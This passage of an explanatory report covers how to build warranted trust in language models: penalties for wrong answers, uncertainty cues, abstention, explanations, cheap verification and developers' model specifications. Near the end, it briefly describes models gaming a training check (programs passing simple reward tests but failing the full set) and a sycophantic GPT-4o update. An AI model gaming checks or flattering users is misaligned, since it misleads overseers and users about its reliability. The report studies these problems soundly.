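Scoring models on correctness can also encourage misleading answers. Adam Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models invent answers partly because most tests give no credit for "I don't know". Wrong answers lose no points, so a model that guesses will score at least as well as one that answers "I don't know".

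Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Each can answer 60 correctly without guessing and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40 right. One model guesses on those 40, and the other responds "I don't know" to each.

| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score with no penalty | Score with a 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | −20 |
| Admits ignorance | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

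With no penalty, the model that guesses wins, although all 30 wrong answers in the table are its own. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before answering and setting the penalty to match. If the required confidence is *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects to gain

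*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

The expected score from answering is positive only if the chance of being right, *p*, is greater than the required confidence, *t*. At a required confidence of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points, so a guess with a 25% chance of being right loses 2 points on average.

How confident a model should be before it answers depends on the use. Someone looking for ideas may welcome a guess that is right a quarter of the time, but a nurse checking a dose will not. Penalizing wrong answers also works only if the model can estimate its own chance of being right. Otherwise, it may withhold many good answers to avoid a few bad ones.

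### Does stated uncertainty help people find mistakes?

A warning such as "I'm not sure" can make people reject wrong answers, but it may also make them reject right ones. Suppose a model gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and people accept 90% of answers that have no warning and 50% of those that do.

| Where the warnings appear | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
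|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 63 | 27 | 70% |
| On all 100 answers | 35 | 15 | 70% |
| On 20 right answers and 20 wrong ones | 55 | 19 | 74% |

Warnings on every answer lower trust without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. People avoid 12 mistakes but also reject 28 right answers. With the selective warnings, they avoid 8 mistakes and reject 8 right answers, because wrong answers are more likely than right ones to have a warning.

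In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions with help from a language model. When the model's answers began with "I'm not sure, but...", people had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often. According to a blog post, tianpan.co's *Confidence Strings, Not Scores* (2026), the participants' own answers also became more accurate, while "It's not clear, but..." had no significant effect. Better accuracy does not by itself show that people got better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, because if a model is wrong often enough, people will do better simply by agreeing with it less.

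The best evidence that stating uncertainty can help people tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones comes from Steyvers and colleagues' study, *What large language models know and what people think they know*. When they changed the wording of explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at making this distinction and estimated the model's accuracy more realistically. The usefulness of such wording is limited by how well the model's confidence predicts whether its answers are right.

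Reyes, Batmaz and Kersten-Oertel found in *Trusting AI* that showing an AI system's uncertainty visually could also increase trust, especially among people with negative attitudes to AI. A review by Mehrotra and colleagues describes a 2008 study of a device that helped soldiers tell friend from enemy. People who knew the device's reliability trusted it and relied on it more than people who did not. Disclosing a good system's uncertainty or reliability may therefore reduce under-trust.

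More detailed uncertainty cues are not always better. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared cues at different levels of detail. Cues about individual relationships within an answer led people to check outside sources less and to depend more on the model and its cues. That saves time if the cues are accurate, but if the model is confidently wrong, they may discourage people from making the check that would have revealed the mistake. *More is not better* (Ojewale and colleagues, 2026) also studies visual uncertainty cues for language models.

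### When the AI gives no advice

A system can also abstain from giving advice on some questions. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how this affects people's response to the advice they do get. Their 455 participants made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. They first chose an option, then saw any advice from the AI and could change their minds. The AI advised one group on every decision and the other on all but two, chosen at random. The researchers had told the second group that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help.

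On the last two decisions, both groups received advice. The effect of the earlier abstentions depended on how participants rated their own financial skills.

| Participants | Accepted advice from an AI that always advised | Accepted advice from an AI that sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 115 with the highest self-ratings | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| The other 340 | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall among people with lower self-ratings could be due to chance. Across all participants, the two effects almost cancel out. If both groups had the same mix of people, about 64% of advice would be accepted either way. A developer who looked only at the average would conclude that abstaining made no difference.

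Among the self-rated experts, abstention seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance rather than increased it. When their first choice was wrong, experts who received constant advice accepted 56.7% of it early on and 41.4% later. Experts whose AI sometimes abstained accepted 60.6% of its advice early on and 67.2% later. Wolczynski and colleagues think constant advice is tiring to evaluate. Experts reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only about 2 percentage points of the increase in acceptance.

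The experiment does not show whether abstention helps people tell good advice from bad, because all the advice was good. More acceptance could only help, and every abstention withheld correct advice. A real system would try to withhold its worst advice, which would make the rest more reliable. Its developer would need to measure how many mistakes this prevented and how many good answers users lost.

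### Explanations and deciding first

Explanations could help people tell an AI's correct answers from its mistakes if people used them to find flaws in its reasoning. In the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were no better at resisting its mistakes than radiologists who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. They gave the AI's wrong diagnosis in 30% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% for the simpler format. The reasoning also took longer to read, averaging 189 words instead of 63. The comparison is rough because GPT-4 made different mistakes in the two formats, but it gives little evidence that the reasoning helped radiologists catch them.

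Designers can also try to make people think before they accept an answer. *Engaging with AI* (2025), a study of health decisions, found that questions from the AI and requests for the user's feedback encouraged people to reflect more. But people may have performed worse, probably because of the extra effort, and they trusted the AI less. Simple visual explanations did not significantly change trust.

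In Bentegeac and colleagues' trial, doctors answered before seeing GPT-5's suggestion. They kept nearly all of their right answers but rejected about half of GPT-5's right corrections. Committing to an answer first may protect people from bad advice but also make them reluctant to take good advice. The trial cannot confirm this because it had no group that saw GPT-5's suggestion before answering. If the AI is much more accurate than its users, asking them to decide first could do more harm than good.

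### Making answers cheap to check

Users who check an answer do not have to judge it by how convincing it looks. A check is worthwhile if it takes less time than it saves on average. If an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong and a mistake would waste an hour, a perfect check is worth up to six minutes. At a 1% chance, it is worth only 36 seconds. Developers can help by making checks faster and by showing which answers most need checking.

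Links to sources make checking faster, but they can also make people less inclined to check. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites research in which people trusted answers with references more, even when the references were invented or irrelevant. Their trust usually fell when they checked the references and found them inaccurate. For someone who never opens a link, references, like a polished interface, can raise trust whether or not the answer is reliable. If a model quoted the supporting passage beside each claim, checking would be quicker, provided other software confirmed the passage was genuine.

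Mathematical proofs allow a much stronger check. If a model writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a separate program can verify every step, and a convincing style doesn't affect the result. Readers still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it does, but this is usually far less work than following the proof.

Few everyday questions allow such a check, and partial checks can mislead. The programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment passed the simple tests used as the training reward but often failed the full set. A developer who trains a model to pass one check should therefore keep other checks out of training and use them to test whether the model has become more reliable or only better at passing the first.

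### What developers say they want

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Models should serve what people value, and users' instructions are usually the clearest sign of that. But a person who asks for praise of a weak business plan may value the business more than the praise, so a model has to judge what the person really wants.

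Anthropic's constitution, a similar document for its Claude models, deals more directly with trust. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic says that Claude should not flatter users, express more or less confidence than it has, or encourage forms of dependence that people would not endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but an aspiring programmer may not be. Anthropic also wants people's trust in AI to respond to whether that trust is warranted, which is close to Jacovi and colleagues' definition of warranted trust.

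These documents state aims, and the GPT-4o update shows that a model can depart from them. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including some from both companies. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results do not show whether current models meet the newer standards.

Tests for sycophancy also need to cover both kinds of error. A model that always blamed the user would get a perfect score on the Reddit posts in Cheng and colleagues' study, because readers had judged every writer to be in the wrong. A better test would include posts whose writers had done nothing wrong, and measure how well a model tells the two kinds of post apart.

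### The case for designing for acceptance

How often people use a model can matter more than how reliable it is. Suppose people answer 70% of questions correctly on their own. One assistant is right 95% of the time, but it is so slow and tiresome that people consult it on only 40% of questions. Another is right 85% of the time, and people consult it on 90%. If people consult the assistant regardless of how hard the question is, and always follow its answer, they will get 80% of questions right with the first assistant and 83.5% with the second, even though the second is less reliable.

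That advantage depends on how the second assistant attracts users. If it agreed with whatever they already thought, they would still get 70% right, however often they used it. But speed and clear writing can attract users without changing which answers a model gives.

In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the response separately from its content. A warm, human-like style had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. A developer may therefore be able to make a model pleasant to use without making it agree with everyone.

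User ratings can also reveal problems that other tests miss. As OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. An accurate answer can still be rude, unclear or about the wrong question, and users are often the best judges of that. Their ratings are less useful for deciding whether a diagnosis is correct or whether they were to blame for an argument. A developer could give ratings more weight when assessing tone and clarity, and rely on independent checks for facts.

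People may also accept a model because they know what to expect from it. Anthis and colleagues point out that people readily rely on calculators, although calculators are nothing like humans. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at conversation, and everyone knows its limits. A language model's limits are much harder to learn. The researchers suggest testing whether people become more willing to use an AI tool when its mistakes follow an easily recognised pattern. If so, a developer could gain users by making errors more predictable, which would also help those users avoid the errors.
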